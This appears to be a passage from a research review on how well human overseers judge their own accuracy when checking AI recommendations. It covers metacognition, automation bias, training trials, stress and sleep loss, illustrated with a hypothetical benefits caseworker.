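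Dogmatism may matter as well. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, asked two samples, of 381 and 417 people, about their political attitudes and had them do a simple visual task. People with more radical views were no worse at the task, but their confidence was less informative about whether they were right. They also lowered their confidence less when they saw further evidence after a wrong answer. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* cites this as one of several studies linking extreme political or moral beliefs to poorer metacognition on basic perceptual tasks.

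The visual task had nothing to do with politics, so loyalty to a cause can't explain the result. The failure to revise is more worrying for an overseer, because a caseworker who approves a refusal and then opens a letter that contradicts it needs to become less sure. However, these correlations across hundreds of people doing a laboratory task don't show that a particular caseworker with strong opinions will ignore the letter.

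### Intelligence and the bias blind spot

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found, in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, that cleverer or more reflective people were no better at seeing their own biases. They described well-known reasoning errors to people, asked how prone they and others were to each one, and measured their cognitive ability and thinking style, such as how much they enjoyed effortful thought. Most people showed the blind spot, rating themselves as less prone to the errors than others. If anything, it was larger in people with higher cognitive ability.

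An innocent explanation is that able people do better than others on most mental tests, so they may reasonably expect to do better here. But West and colleagues also tested whether people committed the errors, and those without a blind spot, who admitted to their biases, were no better at avoiding them.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to see themselves as less biased than others. Scores were stable over time and largely unrelated to intelligence and general decision-making ability. People with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and gained less from training to reduce another bias.

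The two sets of results differ on whether intelligence slightly enlarges the blind spot or has no effect on it, but neither supports the idea that intelligence shrinks it. An agency that recruits bright graduates as overseers may get better decisions, but it has no reason to expect them to be more willing to suspect the system of influencing them.

### What expertise adds

Experience in the job might help overseers know the limits of their judgement more than general intelligence does. But metacognitive sensitivity, which measures how well confidence tracks accuracy, rises with skill, so an expert who seems to have better self-knowledge may just be better at the task.

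In *Face matching and metacognition*, Kramer (2023) tried to separate the two. Passport officers match faces when they compare a traveller with a photograph, and the task is hard when the person is a stranger. Kramer recruited 220 people online, who rated their ability to recognise faces and then took two tests in which they decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They rated their confidence after each pair, and averaged 75% correct on one test and 67% on the other.

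Self-rated ability correlated with the score on the first test at 0.32, close to the average of 0.29 for abilities in general. People had some idea of how good they were at matching faces, but their self-ratings were not accurate enough for a border agency to rely on.

Better face matchers also had more insight into individual decisions. They were about as confident as other people when they were right, but less confident when they were wrong. Scores on the first test predicted insight on the second, which Kramer takes as support for the view that the same competence underlies both doing the task and monitoring it. As Kramer acknowledges, using two tests does not fully separate the measure of ability from the measure of insight, because accuracy on the two tests correlated at 0.61. Better matchers could therefore still have shown more insight because they found the second test easier.

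People who rated their own ability higher also showed more insight, even after Kramer allowed for their test scores. But in Double's study, people who claimed to be good at monitoring themselves did slightly worse on several measures of it. One possible reason is that Kramer's questionnaire asked about experiences with faces, while Double's asked about self-knowledge in general. People may have better evidence of how well they recognise their neighbours than of how self-aware they are.

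Kramer also tried to raise skill to see whether insight would follow. Between two halves of the second test, 113 people read 15 slides with instructions to compare faces feature by feature, concentrating on ears and facial marks. The other 107 read slides on an unrelated subject. The face-matching slides had improved accuracy by about six percentage points in earlier experiments, but did not this time. Accuracy across the whole sample fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.0%, and the face-matching slides had no detectable effect on insight. Because they did not raise skill, the experiment could not test whether insight improves with it.

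### Clinicians, students and laypeople

Medical researchers have directly compared how people with different levels of expertise use AI advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 laypeople decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Its advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When a language model explained the advice in words, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on the cases where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. When people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6 points.

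Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. They conclude that medical expertise makes people resilient to the AI's errors. But the physicians had a much harder task, naming the disease from a list of 445, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy that low has little room to fall, because a physician who deferred completely and replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate.

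The fairer comparison is with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students.

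That count mixes deference with lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI entirely and is right 11.5% of the time. Given two cases that the AI got wrong, the chance that this physician also gets both wrong is 0.885², or 78%, so the physician would probably count as deferential. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* highlights the finding that the most deferential users were the weakest without AI, but this finding has the same problem. Among laypeople, the most deferential users scored 65.8% alone, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Weak performers may well rely on the AI more, but they would also fail more of the cases that the AI got wrong even if they never looked at its answer.

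Deferential physicians also scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. This is some evidence that a reflective style helps people resist bad advice, though the measure has the same flaw.

Without AI, physicians' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.08. With written explanations from the language model, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of these explanations and thought harder about them. For laypeople, explanations of wrong advice made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. The physicians' training may have given them the knowledge to check an explanation, but they had not learned from it how little they could diagnose from a photograph alone.

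Expertise protects people less when the AI answers first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, calls this the weak point in the physicians' resilience. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the AI's suggestion before diagnosing raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points.

Other clinicians have done worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Clinical training therefore does not guarantee that people notice a system's errors. Similarly, an experienced benefit caseworker could catch a crude mistake about employment law but miss a bias that runs through hundreds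 of plausible recommendations.

### Too little reliance on the system

Poor self-assessment can also lead people to reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an early experiment on this, in which 249 people answered logic questions in batches of six. They answered each question alone, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers set the advice to be right on four questions in each batch and wrong on two. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

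| First batch | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 50% | 72% |
| Estimated it correctly | 53% | 61% |
| Overestimated their score | 32% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. This is plausible and fits Scopelliti and colleagues' finding about ignored advice, but the study's design partly produces this result. Suppose two people each guess they got four right. One accepted the AI's good advice and did get four. The other rejected it and got two, so counts as an overestimator. Rejecting the advice made this person's guess too high, whatever they thought of their own ability beforehand.

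He and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a tutorial between the two batches, with four more questions, the right answers and explanations of any mistakes. Among the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves then scored slightly higher, but not significantly. The scores of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

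He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the underestimators too sure of themselves or less willing to rely on the AI because it revealed the AI's mistakes. Regression to the mean is another explanation, since people who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky. Across all participants, those who had taken the tutorial were not significantly more or less accurate on the second batch than those who had not.

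Overseers can place too much confidence in either their own judgement or the system. Many people in this experiment distrusted advice that was right two-thirds of the time and would have raised their scores, whereas people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments trusted a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. A caseworker who overrates their own judgement may overrule a sound grant of benefit, and one who overrates the system may approve an unsound refusal. Telling all caseworkers to be more sceptical of the system would help the second but make the first worse.

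### The weakest operators

He and colleagues also published how self-assessment varied with performance, which shows what an average can conceal.

| Score on the first six questions | People | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 63 | 7 (11%) |
| Middle half | 123 | 48 (39%) |
| Lowest quarter | 63 | 46 (73%) |

Overall, 41% of participants overestimated themselves, but the rate was far lower among the best performers and far higher among the worst. This contrast is exaggerated, because a person who gets all six questions right cannot overestimate their score, and some people in the lowest quarter were only unlucky. But Kramer describes an earlier face-matching study that found a similar difference in people's confidence in individual answers. The best performers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the worst performers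 were about equally confident in both cases.

If low skill and poor insight tend to occur in the same people, their effects compound. Suppose an agency has 200 caseworkers and rechecks the 20% of each caseworker's decisions in which that caseworker is least confident. Of these caseworkers, 180 are wrong 10% of the time and have an AUC2 of 0.70. The other 20 are wrong 30% of the time and have an AUC2 of 0.5, so their confidence is uninformative.

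| | Errors per 100 decisions | Caught by the recheck | Left uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 stronger caseworkers | 10 | about 4 | about 6 |
| 20 weaker caseworkers | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The weaker caseworkers make three times as many errors per person as their colleagues, but leave about four times as many uncaught. They are a tenth of the staff and account for nearly a third of the errors that reach applicants. The average AUC2 across the agency is 0.68, better than in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, so a manager or regulator would see no sign of the problem in that average.

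A baseline is a claim about those 20 people. To support it, researchers would need to know how scores are distributed at the bottom of the range, and scores as noisy as those in Fernandes and colleagues' first study cannot show this. Longer tests of each person would help, especially if they used the kind of decision that the person will oversee. A larger sample would not, because its low scorers would still include both people who lack insight and people who were unlucky.

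In the meantime, an agency could look for the people most at risk by measuring skill, which is easier to measure than insight and at least partly correlated with it. Testing each caseworker on cases with known answers would probably identify many of the 20. It would not identify a caseworker who is right 95% of the time but has no idea which 5% of their decisions are wrong.

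## Trials of training

An agency that cannot reliably pick out the caseworkers who know their own limits could train everyone instead. EU law calls for operators to have the necessary training, without specifying what it should achieve. Researchers have tried giving people feedback on their confidence, teaching them about biases or AI, and letting them practise on systems that fail. The results are useful to an agency only if the improvement lasts and extends to tasks people did not practise.

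### Feedback on confidence

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained people online over eight sessions. In each session, participants made 270 decisions about which of two images had brighter lines, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After every 27 decisions, 29 people received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while the 32 controls received points for how difficult a comparison they could manage. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time, which kept differences in skill from distorting the results. Before and after the training, both groups also did a memory task that they never practised with feedback.

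The trained group's calibration improved on both tasks, while the controls' got worse. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after accounting for the person's skill, also rose in the trained group. The data were inconclusive on whether that gain extended to the memory task.

The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues scored each decision as 1 minus its Brier score, so higher was better. They converted the four ratings into probabilities from 0 to 100%, so a person who was right 75% of the time and gave every decision the same rating would get a score that depended on which rating they chose.

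| Rating given every time | Probability it stood for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 |

Someone who moves from always answering 2 to always answering 3 gains 0.17 points per decision without learning anything about which decisions are wrong. The same change would raise their score on the memory task, which used the same four ratings. People who started with the worst calibration gained the most, but they also had the most to gain from learning how to use the scale, so their improvement may not mean that training would help an agency's weakest self-monitors judge their own decisions.

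Carpenter and colleagues knew that higher confidence ratings alone could improve calibration. They simulated such a shift and found that it would, if anything, lower efficiency, so they concluded that the rise in efficiency was real. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) doubted this and reanalysed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement*. They found that the trained group's average confidence had jumped between the last five decisions of the initial test and the first five of the training. Efficiency had also risen by the first training session, and from then on the change in efficiency did not differ significantly between the two groups.

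When the training began, people started to earn rewards, and the trained group learned a new meaning for the ratings. In the initial test, "very low confidence" would naturally have meant a guess, which is right half the time when there are two options. In training, the lowest rating meant certainty that the answer was wrong. People are seldom certain that an answer they have just given is wrong, so they had reason to use mainly the top two ratings. Rouy and colleagues argue that people can apply a scale more consistently when they use only two of its levels, which could raise efficiency without any better insight.

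They then ran a new version of the training with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100% throughout. Efficiency did not improve compared with the original control group. The Bayes factor was 0.17, so the data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as under their statistical model of an effect. However, they recruited no new controls and analysed only 18 of the 69 people who started. Those 18 may also have begun with higher efficiency than the original trainees, which would have left them less room to improve.

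The replication is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the reanalysis gives only weak evidence against a slow gain during training. But the early jump seriously weakens the claim that eight sessions of practice improved people's self-monitoring, and an agency would have no good reason to pay for the later sessions.

In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested a simpler kind of feedback, telling people after each decision whether it was right. In their first experiment, 443 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. Average meta-*d′*, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, did not differ significantly between people who got feedback (1.23) and those who didn't (1.33). A second experiment gave people 3,500 decisions over seven days, and feedback still did not improve sensitivity.

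Feedback improved calibration. Among people who had received it, those who were better at the task were also more confident on average (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.01 among those who hadn't). This advantage disappeared when everyone did a nearly identical task with red and blue circles and no feedback. People had learned roughly how good they were at one task, but not how to tell which of their answers were wrong. Likewise, a caseworker who learns that they get one resignation case in ten wrong would not know which files to reopen, and might know nothing about their error rate for housing costs.

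Results from children are only slightly more encouraging. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* reports that giving pupils six sessions of feedback on their self-assessments made them a little better at recognising uncertainty, but the gain appeared in only one of two statistical analyses.

### From better estimates to better choices

People can still benefit from knowing their general error rate if it leads them to seek help at the right times. Ngai and Gilbert (2026) tested this with a memory game in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. Half of their 164 participants predicted their score before each of five practice rounds, then learned their actual score and whether their prediction was too high or too low. Afterwards, their predictions were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for people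 who had practised without predictions or feedback.

In the main game, people chose between relying on memory for 10 points per item and using reminders for fewer points. A person who remembers 70% of the items, and gets them all right with reminders, should choose reminders only when they are worth more than 7 points per item, the break-even value. Most people used reminders too readily. They would accept about 1.6 points less than their break-even value without the training, and about 0.8 points less with it. In a second experiment with 416 people, the training again improved their choices, but making predictions without receiving feedback did not help.

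Here, training improved regulation as well as monitoring, but the better monitoring may not have caused the better regulation. Among the trained people in the first experiment, confidence no longer predicted how readily someone chose reminders once Ngai and Gilbert controlled for the person's actual memory. An earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert improved people's predictions without changing their choices, but it did not pay people for choosing well, whereas Ngai and Gilbert gave a bonus to the top half of scorers. Ngai and Gilbert tested everything in one session, so the effect may be short-lived.

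A benefit agency could copy the procedure by asking caseworkers to predict how many of ten closed cases they will get right, then showing them how many they did. This might help them decide which kinds of case to take to a colleague. The agency would need cases with known answers, and a caseworker would have to repeat the exercise for each area of benefit law.

### Training forecasters

Researchers were training people to state probabilities long before they studied AI oversight. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A three-session course had similar results. The similarity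 to Rouy and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that people quickly learn to use a confidence scale and then gain little from further practice.

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence of benefits outside the laboratory. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four years of a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which people estimated the probability of political events around the world. Some forecasters took a training module lasting less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to consider how often similar events had happened. Their Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

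The forecasters had to apply the training to new questions about real events, which is a demanding test of transfer. But a Brier score reflects skill at the task as well as self-knowledge, and the module taught people how to make better forecasts, so the result doesn't show that they got better at telling which of their forecasts were weak. Forecasters also eventually find out whether the event happened, whereas a caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit may never learn of the mistake unless the applicant appeals.

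### Lessons about bias

Lessons about bias train a different judgement, whether something is distorting a person's reasoning. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a training video about common biases with a detective game that taught players about them by eliciting biased judgements and giving personal feedback. They measured six biases across two experiments, including the bias blind spot.

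| | Reduction in bias straight after training | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% or more | 24% or more |
| Video | 19% or more | 19% or more |

These are large effects for a single session, and few other training trials have followed people for as long. The game's larger immediate effect fits Sagarin and colleagues' finding that people learn more from seeing their own mistake than from a general warning. However, the tests resembled the training, so people may have learned to recognise a type of question. This is a particular concern for the bias blind spot, because people who have learned about it know they are supposed to rate themselves as no less biased than others. They can do so without getting better at noticing a bias as it happens.

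In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether debiasing training works when nothing reminds people of it. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session that had reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in the laboratory. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing it was connected to the training. Some happened to do the case before the training and others after. Students who had already been trained were significantly less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis, and their written answers suggested that they had tested it in a less one-sided way.

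Timetables decided who trained first, so the comparison is slightly less secure than one with random assignment. It is still the best evidence here that a short lesson can change decisions in another setting. Confirmation bias matters for oversight too, since a caseworker who has just read "refusal recommended" may look mainly for evidence of resignation in the file. But the students' decisions may have improved because they had learned a routine, such as looking for evidence against the first hypothesis, which people can follow without noticing their own bias. If such a routine works, it helps the benefit applicant, but it does not support the assumption that overseers remain aware of being swayed.

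### Courses on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

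Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which advice each had seen. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but errors were planted in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. ChatGPT use was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

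The result shows that people can complete a substantial course on AI and still do much worse when an AI's advice is wrong. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

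Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistaken suggestion in a colleague's referral letter, and the trial would then not be evidence that physicians defer to machines in particular. Testing this would require showing another group the same errors under a colleague's name. Glickman and Sharot made a similar comparison in their experiment with faces, and people changed their answers more often when they knew the advice came from an AI. The source can therefore matter, though judging faces for half a second is very different from diagnosing a patient.

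The design of a training course depends heavily on whether the physician deferred to the advice because it came from a machine or would have believed anyone, though the difference matters little to the patient. If the problem is that people don't check claims in general, caseworkers need practice comparing recommendations with the file more than they need lectures on language models.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues from the same research group tested whether better information at the moment of decision would help. They recruited 72 physicians whose AI training had to include at least ten hours on a language model, according to the registry entry of the same name on Decentrialz. All could consult recommendations that contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy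 on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians with the traffic light did not need to sense which recommendation was wrong, because the display gave them a clue. The light is therefore a promising safeguard, but its success is not evidence that people can learn to monitor themselves. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Other models may repeat a real system's mistake, and the light would then be green on a case that needs checking. Because the group received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, the trial cannot show which helped.

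### Lessons that change behaviour

Shorter courses have sometimes changed how people use AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they fail, and how to judge and improve their answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of them left out information the chatbot needed.

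| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. In the terms used for the caseworker, it may have improved regulation more than monitoring.

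Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed after the workshop. Neither these answers nor those to a questionnaire about metacognition predicted how pupils used the chatbot or how well they did. An evaluation that relied on questionnaires would therefore have missed the workshop's main effect. The comparison between groups is not fully reliable either, because timetables determined which classes attended the workshop and 27 pupils who had taken it missed the test. If the less motivated pupils were more likely to be absent, the trained group would look better than it was.

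*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and what its limits are. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. Overall, they adopted 52% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this figure, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. Clerc and colleagues' training may have worked better because their pupils practised questioning a chatbot instead of only reading about one, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

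In Maier and colleagues' trial, people practising fractions could ask an AI assistant for hints or for the full answer. After each problem, some of them received a short note on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. People who got these notes asked for full answers on a smaller share of problems, by about 5 percentage points, and scored about 5 points higher on a test without AI. The notes seem to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for one full answer after another. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too in 56% of cases with the notes and 70% without them.

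Their self-assessment did not measurably improve. Among the trial's 704 participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their test scores (p = 0.219) or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.662). The evidence on predictions is fairly informative, but the evidence on confidence is much weaker because the test had only six questions. Maier and colleagues also had to leave out 303 people who got all six right or all six wrong, because confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a person has only one kind. The notes might have improved self-monitoring by an amount this test could not detect. But the trial shows that people can change how they use AI without any visible gain in self-knowledge, so a manager who sees better habits after a course should not infer that people judge their own performance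 better.

### Practice with failures

Some training lets operators experience a system's mistakes instead of just being told about them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which medical students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then practise with a chatbot. The idea appeared earlier in research on industrial automation.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do, and participants could check the diagnosis against other readings. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's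 advice, but still fewer than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. The experiment was too small to establish how far the training reduces such errors.

Checking more does not always prevent errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports later experiments with a similar task, in which a failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did. But some participants followed a wrong recommendation even though they had looked at the information that contradicted it. Some discounted what they had read, and others apparently looked at it without taking it in. An agency that measures oversight by counting the documents a caseworker opens would record these people as careful.

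Practice with one kind of failure may also leave people unprepared for another. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. The automation always worked for some of them, while for others it missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the aid could miss faults, but that it could be trusted when it did report one. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test.

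Suppose the benefit agency builds its exercises around obvious mistakes, such as a recommendation that has the wrong applicant's name. Caseworkers may become good at catching those and conclude that a recommendation with the right name is safe. They would still miss errors caused by an employment register that is a month out of date. The agency can train caseworkers on that problem only if it already knows about it, so practice with failures works best for weaknesses that someone has already found.

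### What a training certificate shows

A certificate of attendance shows that an operator took a course. All 44 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial could have presented one, including those who went on to accept the planted errors. The certificate would be stronger evidence if good trials had shown that the course works, but it still would not show that the course had worked for this operator. Suppose that caseworkers in an agency of 200 catch an average of 50% of known errors before a course and 60% after it. Everyone may have improved by 10 points, or 40 people may have improved by 50 points and the other 160 not at all, but all 200 would hold the same certificate. A course that worked before can also fail when it is tested again, as happened with the face-matching slides that Kramer tested.

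A final exam would help only if it tested how well caseworkers judge recommendations. Having them review realistic files that include known errors would be more informative than asking how language models work, because people can know this without applying it. A questionnaire about their own habits would be no better, since the pupils' answers did not predict what they did with the chatbot. The files would also need to include sound recommendations, because a caseworker could catch every error by rejecting everything, and teaching can increase unjustified rejections, as it did among Puppart and Aru's students.

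Even a well-designed exam would leave a lot of uncertainty about any one caseworker. If a caseworker catches eight errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Adding ten more errors to the exam would narrow the interval, but not enough to distinguish an adequate overseer from a good one. The score would also depend on skill and diligence as well as self-monitoring. To test self-monitoring itself, the agency would have to collect a confidence rating on each of hundreds of files.

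Training certificates also go out of date. Morewedge and colleagues tested people two months or more after a lesson, Sauer and colleagues after a week, and Clerc and colleagues after two days. None of these intervals supports treating a course taken last year as proof of what an operator can do now, particularly if the provider has since updated the system. A more useful certificate would record the version of the system, the kinds of failure the operator practised on, how many known errors they caught, how many sound recommendations they wrongly rejected, and the date.

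## What time pressure, stress, fatigue and stakes do

Operators usually take exams when they are rested and have time to think. At work, a benefits caseworker may be on the fortieth file of the day after a bad night, with a quota to meet. This pressure could weaken oversight simply by causing more wrong decisions. It could also weaken the caseworker's self-knowledge, by making them more confident about all their decisions alike or worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

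Suppose that in every 100 decisions, a rested caseworker gets 20 wrong and doubts 20, including 10 of the wrong ones. Each of the other rows below changes one thing about this caseworker.

| | Wrong decisions | Decisions doubted | Wrong and doubted | Wrong and not doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Worse at the task | 30 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| More confident in general | 20 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
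| Doubts no better than chance | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Each change leaves 15 or 16 errors that the caseworker does not doubt, up from 10. An agency that saw only those errors could not tell which change had occurred, although the remedies differ. A caseworker who makes more mistakes needs fewer files or more help. One who has become too confident could reopen files even when only slightly unsure. One whose doubts are a poor guide to which decisions are wrong needs someone else to choose which files to recheck. Many studies of pressure cannot distinguish these changes either, because the researchers recorded only errors or asked for a single overall self-rating.

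### Stress

Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, looked specifically for a loss of sensitivity. They had 120 Chilean students give a filmed talk and do mental arithmetic in front of three unsupportive judges, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. A year later, 27 of these students made 320 visual decisions each and rated their confidence. Nine had shown a high cortisol response, nine a medium response and nine a low response.

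All three groups were right about 83% of the time, and their average confidence was 84%, but their metacognitive sensitivity differed. The average AUC2 was 0.68 in the high group, 0.73 in the medium group and 0.78 in the low group. In the earlier example, where a colleague rechecks the 20 least confident decisions in every 100, the recheck would catch about 7 of the 20 errors at an AUC2 of 0.68 and about 10 at 0.78.

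These figures do not show that stress caused the difference, because Reyes and colleagues had no unstressed comparison group. They interrupted everyone halfway through the task to tell them there was a problem with their responses, and reported anxiety rose about equally in all three groups. The high responders' heart rates did vary more during the first half of the task, which Reyes and colleagues take as a sign of stress. But people who release more cortisol may also differ from others in lasting ways, and groups of nine are too small to estimate the size of any effect precisely.

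A later experiment changed cortisol directly. Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020), in *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, gave 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of the hormone, and 24 men a placebo. The men then made 300 visual decisions in five blocks. Metacognitive efficiency was lower in the hydrocortisone group overall (p < 0.001), but average confidence and reported stress were the same in both groups. The hormone apparently made the men's confidence less informative without making them feel any different, so they had no cue to trust their own judgement less.

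This result is harder to interpret because efficiency differed only in the first three blocks, while cortisol stayed higher in the treated group through all five. Reyes and colleagues suggest that slower effects of the hormone may have helped people think better after about an hour. The treated men were also better at the visual task, though only in the second block, and a higher *d′* can lower efficiency by itself. The analysis adjusted for this, but with only 60 decisions per block the scores would be noisy.

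Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024), in *Hot metacognition*, put people under stress and found no harm on average. The 27 volunteers, all recorded as female at birth, took a picture memory test at home and a second one after 12 minutes of alternately holding a hand in iced water and doing arithmetic in front of a critical assessor. Memory, average confidence and metacognitive efficiency were all about the same in both tests. However, the 95% range for the change in efficiency was −0.22 to 0.27, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. It also had no unstressed group, so practice on the first test may have hidden some harm.

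People who rated the procedure as worse did have lower efficiency afterwards. Their score combined ratings of unpleasantness, stress and pain, but when Smith and colleagues analysed these separately, only unpleasantness was related to efficiency. The cause could also run the other way, since people with poorer self-monitoring may find such a procedure more unpleasant. In a second experiment, 36 people with intrusive memories of a stressful or traumatic event had about the same efficiency as 44 people without them, which is some evidence against lasting damage.

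### Lost sleep and long sessions

People who have not slept generally realise that they are performing worse. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to a night without sleep or a normal night's sleep. The next day, participants took five short tests on a phone, three times each, and after each one rated how well they had done. In the rested group, 68% of ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 51% in the sleep-deprived group. The sleep-deprived group did slightly worse on most of the tests, so it was right to rate itself lower.

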